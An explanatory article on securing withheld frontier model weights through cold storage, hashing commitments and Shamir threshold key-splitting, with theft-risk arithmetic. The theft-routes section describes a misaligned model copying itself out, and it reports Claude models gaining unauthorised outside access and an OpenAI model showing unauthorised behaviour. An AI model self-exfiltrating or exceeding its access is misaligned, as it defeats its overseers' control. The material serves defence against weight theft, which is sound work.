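# Deleting, locking or placing in custody a frontier AI model withheld during a pause

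## What it means to withhold a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI system near the limit of what any developer can build at a given time. A *withheld model* is a frontier model that its developer has built but decided not to deploy for now. Developers withheld models several times in 2026, mostly because tests showed that a model was too good at breaking into computer systems or too likely to exceed its instructions. A *pause* is a period, voluntary or imposed, in which the training or deployment of frontier models is stopped or restricted.

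A developer that decides not to release a model to customers still has the model as a file on its computers. Somebody could steal that file, or the developer could change its mind and use it. The developer, or a government that has ordered the pause, then has to decide whether to keep the file in use behind better defences, lock it away, give it to someone else to hold, or delete it and train the model again later.

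### Weights, and what a copy is worth

A large language model turns text into numbers and combines them, layer by layer, with billions or trillions of other numbers, called *weights*, to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. A later stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts them further towards answers and actions that earn a high score. Models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights. The program that runs them is short by comparison, and much of that kind of software is public.

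*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models (those that anyone may download) at around 1 terabyte. That is the size of a trillion weights at one byte each, and it fits on a portable drive. Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so the figure is only a guide to the size of a withheld frontier model.

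Making the file is another matter. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train a frontier model, and a single cluster of a few GPUs to run it. Some round numbers show where the gap comes from. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while running the model takes about 2 per weight for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses all of them for every token (many large models use only a fraction) and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training then takes

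$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 9,500 years, so the developer spreads the work over some 35,000 chips and finishes in 100 days. A token of output costs 2 × 10¹² operations, or one two-hundredth of a second of the same chip's arithmetic. The binding constraint on running the model is memory, because the weights have to fit: six chips with 192 gigabytes each will hold a terabyte, and servers with eight are common. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware than this, but a thief doesn't have millions of customers.

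That is why holding the weights is worth nearly as much as having trained them. The holder avoids the whole cost of training, can make as many copies as storage allows, and can train the model a little further, which may be enough to stop it refusing dangerous requests. But the weights don't come with the training data, the code or the staff who would know how to build the next model. Barnett notes that this gap may narrow if a model can automate AI research, because running it could drive rapid progress without a large training cluster.

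### Encryption at rest

Cryptography solves most of the problem of guarding a stored file. *Encryption at rest* means keeping data encrypted while it is stored on a disk or tape. A cipher such as AES-256 combines the file with a 256-bit (32-byte) key and produces output that nobody without the key can tell from random noise. Decrypting it with the key restores the original file bit for bit. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, roughly 10⁷⁷, so trying them all is hopeless.

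The encryption key is about 30 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte file, but the file can't be read without it. A thief who steals only the encrypted disks can't use the model, and neither can the owner if every copy of the key is lost, however many disks survive. This makes it possible to control who can open a model by controlling who holds the key.

Encryption at rest protects a model only while nobody is using it. Ordinary chips calculate with unencrypted numbers, so running the model means decrypting the weights into memory, where an intruder or an insider may be able to reach them. Encryption also protects only the copies that somebody has encrypted, and there are usually many copies. According to Barnett, frontier training places many instances of the weights on different hardware and saves numerous *checkpoints*, copies from particular moments in the run. Encrypting the final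 version with a strong key gives little protection if an unencrypted checkpoint from the last week of training is still on some server.

### What developers withheld in 2026

By that standard, the withheld models of 2026 were hardly locked. Their developers restricted who could use them and for what, but in most cases kept running them.

The first case was Claude Mythos Preview, from the developer Anthropic. In April the company called it too dangerous to make publicly available, in particular because of its cybersecurity capabilities, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts. General release stopped. Controlled access for people defending computer systems went ahead, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026), a page that carries an "AI-generated" label and deserves corresponding caution. Two months later Anthropic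 released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. (US export controls then took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days in June, a suspension that Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes.)

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary that quotes him, adds that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Unauthorised access is far less serious than copying a model's weights, but if the report is right, the access restrictions failed that day.

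Next, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for its model Astra under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

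Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of its AI development over safety concerns. But some Astra training and evaluation continued throughout, where it met the new requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) into the secured environments first. Putting that work first is sensible, and it shows the main difficulty with locking up a model, since researchers need to run the model to do the work that might make it safe to release.

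The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and announced that OpenAI would soon release Astra, with its most advanced cyber capabilities available only to a group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that day that these testers included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. The announcement came 25 days after the first warning.

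In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that matches GPT-6 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. A developer in this position has an obvious reason to keep the shelved weights, since more training may fix a model that oversteps its limits.

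Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the simplest case. On 30 September, the company announced that it would withhold the model from the public for now and give only a restricted group access, as the news agency AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered several delays, which are easy to confuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the release of a finished model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* apply them to the next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), whose start moved from November to January. The second reading looks right, because Johnson's quotations from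 Amodei describe two other steps and give no length for either. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were good enough. It had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, "limiting its use while we continued testing".

Only those two steps concern withheld models, because a model whose pre-training has not begun has no weights to steal. Work continued during all three delays. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* mentions smaller-scale internal research, and outside evaluators embedded in the company kept "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei did not present any of this as a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead.

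Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches sharply criticizes Anthropic on this point, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security work is finished. The same commentary concedes that there is better evidence in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect against weight theft. A false statement there carries legal risk. The disclosure supports the claim that a training date moved, but it doesn't show who could still open the weights of the models already trained.

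The developers have said almost nothing on that question. OpenAI's three statements on Astra give no location for the weights and do not mention deleting or sealing them. The closest they come is a reference on 7 August to "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", which does not specify who holds the keys. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, but does not say which models are in them. Anthropic's earlier measures also protected models in use. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced a security standard meant to keep outsiders from obtaining weights. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, notes that the standard included limits on outbound network traffic, which would make it hard for a thief to move such a large file out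 unnoticed.

None of the three companies appears to have said publicly where it keeps a withheld model's weights, or that it has deleted or sealed them. Companies have good security reasons not to publish the location, so their silence is weak evidence about what they do in private. The sensible working assumption is that developers keep withheld weights on systems that can run them.

### The options and the two tests

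That arrangement, continued internal use behind stronger defences, is the baseline. The alternatives, which a developer can combine, are these:

- Cold storage keeps the weights on media connected to no network and to no computer able to run the model.
- A threshold scheme encrypts the weights and divides the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of the holders can unlock the model together and fewer than *k* cannot.
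- A time-lock encrypts the weights in a way meant to open only after a set time, with no person able to open them earlier.
- Locked research access keeps the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware that runs the model and lets researchers use it through a narrow interface, without being able to copy it.
- Custody gives the weights, or part of the means to unlock them, to a party other than the developer, such as a government or an international body.
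- Deletion erases every copy and leaves the developer to train an equivalent model again if anyone wants it back.

A model is *sealed* when nobody can run or copy it without following a defined unlocking procedure. Several of these options are meant to achieve this. A model in cold storage is sealed only if someone with access to the drive cannot run or copy the model just by plugging the drive in.

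Two tests apply to every option. The first is theft risk, or how likely it is that someone without authority, including an employee, obtains working weights. The second is how much computing power, staff, data and time it would take to recreate the model if the weights were gone, and how much safety research on the model would be impossible in the meantime. Deletion destroys the weights deliberately, but locking a model can have the same effect if the key is lost.

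## Offline storage and the theft routes it closes

How hard a withheld model is to steal depends on who is trying. Most writers on the subject use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, who interviewed security specialists from government, industry and AI companies. The scale sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the skill and money behind an operation, and each class has a matching security level.

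| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
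| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 |

RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that can "likely" stop their class of attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for that level, compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the highest levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

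### Where developers stand on the scale

No frontier developer seems to have published an independent audit against these levels, so the public figures are estimates. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few had started on SL4 and some were much lower. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3 with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets certain machines run only approved programs, which is an SL4 measure. Its caps on outbound traffic fall short of SL4 because it enforces them in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

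Anthropic's description of its own security fits that estimate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, the protections are aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not aimed at sophisticated insiders or at states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but declines to promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attempts.

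SL3 is a poor match for the models that developers withheld in 2026, because they withheld most of them for their hacking skill, which a state intelligence service would want. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, and a withheld model offers the public no legitimate access. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that no single company can handle state threats alone.

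A pause makes a model's weights easier to protect from theft, because the model no longer has to serve customers. RAND assumed that a frontier model has to be online for its customers, and thought that serving them at SL5 would take further research and development. For weights not in production use, RAND's SL5 recommendations already called for storage on a completely isolated network, under rules that would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. A developer that has stopped serving a model can adopt that arrangement without waiting for the research, and can go further by disconnecting the weights from any computer able to run them.

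### How weights leave a developer

RAND identified 38 routes for stealing model weights and found that attackers had already used the great majority of them against real systems. The table groups these routes into broad categories and adds the model's own actions, a route that has become more pressing since 2024. The last column shows how each route is affected when the only copies are encrypted and stored offline.

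| Route | What it covers | With the model in cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Software flaws, stolen logins, faulty access controls | Closed |
| Use of the model | Training a copy on its outputs, or working out weights from them | Closed, except for outputs already collected |
| Leaks from hardware | Tapped cables, electronic emissions | Closed |
| The model's own actions | A running model copying itself or opening a way in | Closed |
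| Supply chain | Compromised software, equipment or contractors | Mostly closed; storage equipment and vault contractors remain |
| Insiders | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | Open, but to far fewer people |
| Physical access | Burglary, armed break-in, seizure by a state | Open |
| Stray copies | Forgotten or badly protected duplicates | Open |

A model kept on a tape in a safe cannot be reached with an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get such a key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out.

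The model's own actions are a newer concern. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) as a distinct kind of insider, since it might try to copy itself out. The weakness that would allow this can exist even if no model has escaped that way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The models had reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a third-party test environment. The isolation of a running computer depends on settings, which people sometimes get wrong and which a disconnected tape doesn't have.

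Caps on outbound traffic delay the theft of a model's weights by less than the file size suggests, because a thief can compress the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that with compression, moving the weights out could take days instead of months.

Cold storage is a stronger measure than an *air gap*, which separates a network from all outside networks but leaves its computers working. People inside an air-gapped network can still run the model, and the model can still act on whatever it can reach there. Air gaps also make ordinary work difficult. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments for its main workflows, largely to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and had put little of that effort into the physical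 security to match. Cold storage mostly avoids this problem because nobody has to work inside it, but safety research on the model stops until somebody takes it out again.

### Putting a model into cold storage

No developer appears to have published a procedure for this. Ordinary archiving practice and the draft from Thiergart and colleagues supply most of one.

The developer first has to list every copy and version of the model. Besides the final weights, there may be checkpoints, backups, compressed versions that need less computing power, and copies at cloud providers or outside evaluators. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies list all the models they use internally, including some that are easy to miss, such as versions without safeguards that are used for testing and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A version without safeguards may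 be more useful to a thief than the official model. The developer also has to decide what to keep. The weights are harder to run again without the configuration files, the software that runs the model and the *tokeniser*, which turns text into the numbered units the model reads. All of this, with a few important checkpoints, comes to several terabytes.

Next, staff write the package to storage media on an isolated computer in a guarded room. The computer generates a random key and encrypts everything before it reaches the media, and the key leaves the room separately. Dividing the key among several holders prevents one person from losing or misusing it. Thiergart and colleagues would also require encrypted media for any large transfer between their most protected zones, because the network links out of those zones would be deliberately too slow to carry a model.

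Staff then read back every copy and compare its hash with the original's. It is also worth doing one full rehearsal, in which staff decrypt a copy on an isolated machine, load the model and check that it gives the expected answers to a fixed set of prompts. The developer should remove the online copies only after these checks, because a mistake discovered later would be permanent. Removing them is a large task, and the vault does little to prevent theft until they are all gone.

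The media go to at least two vaults, far enough apart that one fire or flood can't reach both. Suppose each vault has an independent 1% chance per year of destroying its copy. With two vaults, the chance of losing both copies in the same year is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. If each vault also has a 1% yearly chance of a burglary, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy rises from 1% to about 2%. That is a good trade as long as the thief gets only encrypted data, and a bad one if anyone has stored the key alongside. Thiergart and colleagues, borrowing from US rules for classified material, set a maximum response time for alarms: 15 minutes where the material is in approved locked containers, and 5 minutes where it is lying open.

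Access should require two people. The draft standard requires two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times, and two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. At least one approver of any weight operation must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic already requires two-party approval for access to weights, but the published version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls it lists, without identifying which six. For a cold store, it makes sense to use different pairs for the vault and the key, so that no two people can obtain both a tape and its key.

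After that, the developer has to go on re-reading the media and copying them to new ones before they decay.

### Committing to the weights with a hash

SHA-256, a *cryptographic hash function*, reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit number called its *digest*. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest, because the best general method needs around 2¹²⁸ attempts. A developer that publishes a model's digest on the day it seals the model therefore can't later pass off a different file as the original.

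Two digests are more useful than one. A digest of the encrypted file lets a vault operator check the media at any time without the key and without learning anything about the model. A digest of the unencrypted weights lets whoever eventually opens the package confirm that the same model came out as went in. Publishing the second has a small drawback, because a buyer of stolen weights could use it to check that the goods are genuine. The developer can avoid this by publishing

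$$c = H(r \,\|\, W),$$

where *W* is the weights, *r* is a long random number that the developer keeps secret for now, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Revealing *r* later allows anyone who holds the weights to verify the commitment. (The developer must look after *r* as carefully as the key, or nobody can ever check.)

Hashing the file in pieces also helps staff repair damage. A 5-terabyte package cut into 1-gigabyte pieces gives a 160-kilobyte list of 5,000 digests, each 32 bytes long, and the developer need only publish a digest of that list. When staff later read the file, they can check each piece against the list and replace any damaged ones from the other vault.

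The commitment doesn't show that no other copy exists or that the file is the model in question, since a developer could seal an older model and publish a valid digest of that. Outside evaluators could help establish which model was sealed by recording the digest of the weights they test. As of October 2026, Anthropic has a prototype that can check that a production system's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This may eventually help, because if other people could run the check, they could connect a model they had used to the file in the vault.

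### Media, lifetimes and cost

Several terabytes is a small archive by commercial standards. The figures below are approximate, for one 5-terabyte copy.

| Medium | Capacity of one unit | Life on the shelf | Cost of media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic tape (LTO-9) | 18 TB | Up to 30 years, by manufacturers' ratings | About $100, plus a drive at about $5,000 |
| Hard disk | 20 TB or more | Around 5 years before replacement is prudent | A few hundred dollars |
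| Solid-state drive | 4 to 8 TB | One year guaranteed for a worn consumer drive; usually longer | Several hundred dollars or more |
| Archival optical disc | 100 GB | Decades or centuries, by manufacturers' claims | $500 to $1,000 for 50 discs |

Solid-state drives are the worst choice, because they store data as electric charge that leaks away without power. Hard disks have moving parts that can seize. Tape is the usual medium for long-term storage, but reading it depends on having a compatible, working drive. LTO-10 drives, on sale since 2025, can't read LTO-9 tapes, so a developer should store two working drives with the tapes and move to a newer format every five to ten years. At 400 megabytes a second, reading 5 terabytes takes about three and a half hours, so checking every copy once a year is feasible.

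Three tape copies and two drives cost about $10,300. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the equipment comes to about one part in 7,500 of that. People cost far more than tape. One guard around the clock at each of two sites, at an assumed $50 an hour, comes to

$$2 \times 8{,}760 \times \$50 \approx \$876{,}000$$

a year. Even so, this is around 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and a developer that already has guarded buildings would pay less. Expense is not a serious argument against cold storage. Nor is decay, for pauses like those of 2026, which lasted weeks or months. Any medium in the table would survive that. Lifetimes begin to matter if a government withholds a model indefinitely, because someone then has to keep paying for the checks after the people who sealed the model have left.

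### What cold storage leaves open

Sealing a model does nothing about copies already stolen. RAND notes that most sophisticated intruders stay in a network for years before being discovered, so a developer that has detected no intrusion can't conclude that its weights haven't been stolen. Offline storage achieves less the longer a model was in use before the decision to withhold it, and the more machines have held it. It also doesn't secure the methods developers use to build their models. According to a second RAND report, these "algorithmic insights" are harder to guard than weights because they are spread so widely.

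The people who copy the weights to offline media have the best opportunity to steal them. For a few hours, they have the unencrypted weights, the equipment to copy them and a legitimate reason to be carrying storage media, so they may need only one extra tape. Counting blank media in and out, recording serial numbers and destroying the disks in the computer used for copying all help, but these measures depend on the second person in the room paying attention.

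RAND includes US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. One of these breaches was a theft from a CIA development network that had no connection to the internet. In the spring of 2016, Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied backup files containing the agency's hacking tools, using administrator access that the agency thought it had withdrawn. The CIA learned of the loss only in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The agency's task force estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure is many times the size of a frontier model. It also found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective control on removable media. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022.

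The network isolation seems to have kept outsiders out in that case, but one person could reach the backups and carry them off, and nobody was checking. Sealed storage would have avoided some of this risk. Schulte's files were on a live system that many people used, whereas a tape in a locked container gives an insider far fewer chances to steal it, and encryption under a key he didn't hold would have made the copies useless to him. But a sealed model is exposed to the same kind of theft whenever the media are out of the container and the key is nearby.

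Theft of the encrypted tapes from the vault is a smaller worry if the key is kept elsewhere. AES-256 should remain secure even against a large quantum computer, which would still need something like 2¹²⁸ steps to find the key. That protection could fail if the developer encrypts the AES key with an older public-key method such as RSA, because a thief can store the tapes for decades and a large quantum computer could break RSA. The more realistic danger is that a government takes the tapes and compels the key-holders to cooperate. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that companies have much more difficulty protecting themselves where intelligence services use state power at home.

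Restoring the model reopens the theft routes that cold storage had closed. The weights are loaded unencrypted onto ordinary chips, the computers need software and staff, and the model is soon reachable again. If the developer wants only a brief test, it can load the model on a few isolated machines and wipe them afterwards. A full return to service puts copies on many servers at once, perhaps in data centres that didn't exist when the model was sealed. Anthropic expects its own exposure to grow in this way as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. Attackers will also have had the whole pause to improve, and the developer may have lost the people who knew the old system. It would be prudent to agree on the minimum security for restoration before the model is sealed, because commercial pressure to skip precautions will be strongest on the day the pause ends.

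## Splitting the decryption key among several parties

After encrypting the tapes, a developer still has to guard the key. If it keeps only one copy, it can lose the model to a fire, a forgotten password or a death. Keeping five copies makes that unlikely but gives a thief five places to steal the key from. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses this problem with a threshold scheme, which splits the key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them restore it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

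Cutting the key into pieces doesn't achieve this. If five people each hold a fifth of a 256-bit key, a thief with four of the pieces has only about 2⁵¹ possibilities left, which a modest cluster can try in days. Padlocks don't work well either. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must be unable to open a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys.

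### How the scheme works

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, *k* points determine one curve whose formula uses powers of *x* up to *k* − 1. Shamir sets the key as the height of such a curve at *x* = 0 and gives each holder the height at a different nonzero value of *x*. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after dividing by that prime counts. Modulo 17, for example, 23 is the same as 6.

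Take a 3-of-5 scheme with the prime 17 and the secret 6. The computer that creates the shares, known as the *dealer*, picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and forms

$$q(x) = 6 + 4x + 3x^2 \pmod{17}.$$

Holders 1 to 5 receive *q*(1) to *q*(5), which are 13, 9, 11, 2 and 16. The dealer then erases the formula. When holders 1, 2 and 3 want the secret back, a standard rule for fitting a curve through three points gives

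$$q(0) = 3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3) = 39 - 27 + 11 = 23 \equiv 6 \pmod{17}.$$

Holders 1, 3 and 4 use different multipliers and get the same answer, 2 × 13 − 2 × 11 + 2 = 6.

Now suppose a thief has the shares of holders 1 and 2. The rule then reads 39 − 27 + *q*(3), or 12 + *q*(3). If holder 3's share is 0, the secret is 12; if it is 1, the secret is 13; and so on through all 17 possible shares, each of which gives a different secret. The dealer chose its numbers at random, so every one of these is equally likely, and the thief knows no more about the secret than before the theft. A faster computer doesn't help, and neither does a quantum computer. (AES gives a weaker guarantee, because it is secure only as long as nobody can search its keys or find a shortcut.)

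A real scheme uses a prime a little above 2²⁵⁶, which makes each share about 32 bytes long, short enough to print on a sheet of paper. The same method would work on the weights directly, but each share would be as large as the model.

### Checking, refreshing and using the shares

The basic scheme assumes an honest and competent dealer. A faulty one could hand out five numbers that don't lie on one curve, and nobody would notice until three holders tried to open the model. *Verifiable* secret sharing lets each holder check its share on the day it arrives. In the version that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the dealer also publishes a disguised form of each number in the formula. For the example above, it could use powers of 64 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps. It would publish 64⁶, 64⁴ and 64³, which come to 81, 61 and 9. Holder 2, whose share is 9, works out that 64⁹ is 8 and compares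 this with

$$81 \times 61^2 \times 9^4 \equiv 8 \pmod{103}.$$

The results match because the exponents of 64 in the product add up to the same sum that produced the share, 6 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17.

Anyone could work back from 81 to the secret in this small example, but if the numbers had several hundred digits, only a large quantum computer could. For a model that may stay sealed for decades, a 1991 variant by Torben Pedersen is safer, because no computer, however powerful, can learn anything about the key from its published numbers. Neither version shows that the key decrypts the tape, so it would be sensible to do the full rehearsal with a key rebuilt from the shares before anyone deletes the online copies.

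The holders can also change their shares without changing the key by adding a random curve that is zero at *x* = 0, such as 5*x* + 9*x*². The shares in the example become 10, 4, 5, 13 and 11, and the first three still give 30 − 12 + 5 = 23, which is 6 modulo 17. But a thief who stole the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and later steals the new share of holder 3 gets 39 − 27 + 5 = 17, which is 0 instead of 6. Shamir recommended frequent changes for this reason. If each holder contributes its own random curve of this kind, they can change the shares without anyone rebuilding the key.

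Refreshing works only if the holders destroy their old shares, since any three old shares can still decrypt the model. Refreshing also requires a holder who has lost a share to admit it, and the others can then compute a replacement.

The remaining weakness is the day of opening. In the basic scheme, three holders type their shares into one computer, which then has the whole key. *Threshold decryption* avoids this. The developer encrypts the tape's AES key under a public key whose private counterpart exists only as shares. The result includes a number *c*, and recovering the AES key requires *c* raised to the power of the private key. Each holder raises *c* to the power of its own share and sends only the result. With the original shares from the example, and a *c* whose powers repeat every 17 steps, the computer combines the results as

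$$(c^{13})^3 \times (c^{9})^{-3} \times c^{11} = c^{23} = c^{6}.$$

It now has *c*⁶, but the private key, 6, has never been on any machine. The holders can also generate the private key jointly, so that no dealer ever knows it. That step is easy to get wrong. A paper on election trustees, announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), found an insecure protocol in one of the only published references for it.

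Threshold decryption adds less protection for a single sealed model than it seems to. The private key stays secret, but the tape's AES key and the model's weights are both exposed on the computer that opens the tape. The benefit is greater if the same holders guard several models, because they can open one without exposing the key to the others.

The method with *c* also fails against a large quantum computer, and replacements are still under development. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invited cryptographers to submit designs to NIST, the US standards agency. Submitters must prove their designs secure against holders who actively cheat. Some attackers decide whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, and a competent intelligence service would probably attack this way. Security against them is difficult to prove, so submitters need only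 argue for it without a full proof. By late October 2026, NIST had listed 60 entries from three rounds of previews, including a verifiable sharing scheme and several designs for quantum-resistant threshold decryption, but had not yet confirmed deadlines for the full submissions. A developer that wants to seal a model now can use the basic 1979 scheme, which doesn't depend on this work.

### Theft against loss

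A higher *k* makes theft harder and loss more likely. Suppose there are five holders, and each has a 5% chance per year that a thief copies its share and a separate 5% chance of losing it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief needs at least three shares, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.05^{i}\, 0.95^{5-i} \approx 0.00116,$$

or about 0.12%. Losing the key also takes three failures, so the chance of that is the same.

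| Scheme | Chance per year that a thief gets the key | Chance per year that nobody can open the model again |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-5 (five full copies) | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A 3-of-5 split is about 40 times better than a single holder against both theft and loss. It follows Shamir's suggestion of *n* = 2*k* − 1, which tolerates *k* − 1 thefts and *k* − 1 losses. It may still not be the best choice, because theft and loss aren't equally harmful. A developer can pay to retrain a lost model but can't take back a stolen one. On these figures, 4-of-5 does less expected harm if theft is more than about 19 times as bad as loss. 5-of-5 is hard to justify, since 4-of-5 already makes theft very unlikely.

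The IACR used the all-or-nothing version for its 2025 election, which ran from 13 October to 14 November (IACR 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost his part. Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association threw out the election and announced a new one in which two of the three trustees would be enough. Under the same 5% assumptions, this change cuts the chance of a lockout from 14% to 0.7%, but it raises the chance that an outsider obtains the key from about 0.01% to 0.7% and lets any two trustees collude.

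These were experts in this kind of system, and they had to keep the key for only weeks. They could also ask everyone to vote again, whereas replacing a sealed model whose key was lost would require repeating the training run.

The yearly figures hold over a longer period only if the holders refresh their shares, because otherwise thefts accumulate. Without refreshes, each holder has a 40% chance of having its share copied within ten years, and the chance that a thief has at least three of the five shares is about 32%. With yearly refreshes, the ten-year figure is about 1.2%. The chance of losing the key over ten years is also about 32% if nobody checks for missing shares, and about 1.2% if someone checks each year and replaces them.

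All of this arithmetic assumes that the holders fail independently, and they often won't. Suppose all five keep their shares on the same model of smart card, and there is a 1% chance per year that a flaw in the card exposes every share at once. The yearly chance of theft in the 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12% to

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00116 \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1%. Moving to 5-of-5 brings it down only to 1%, and adding another fifty holders with the same card doesn't help at all. A common employer, building or court can have the same effect as a common smart card.

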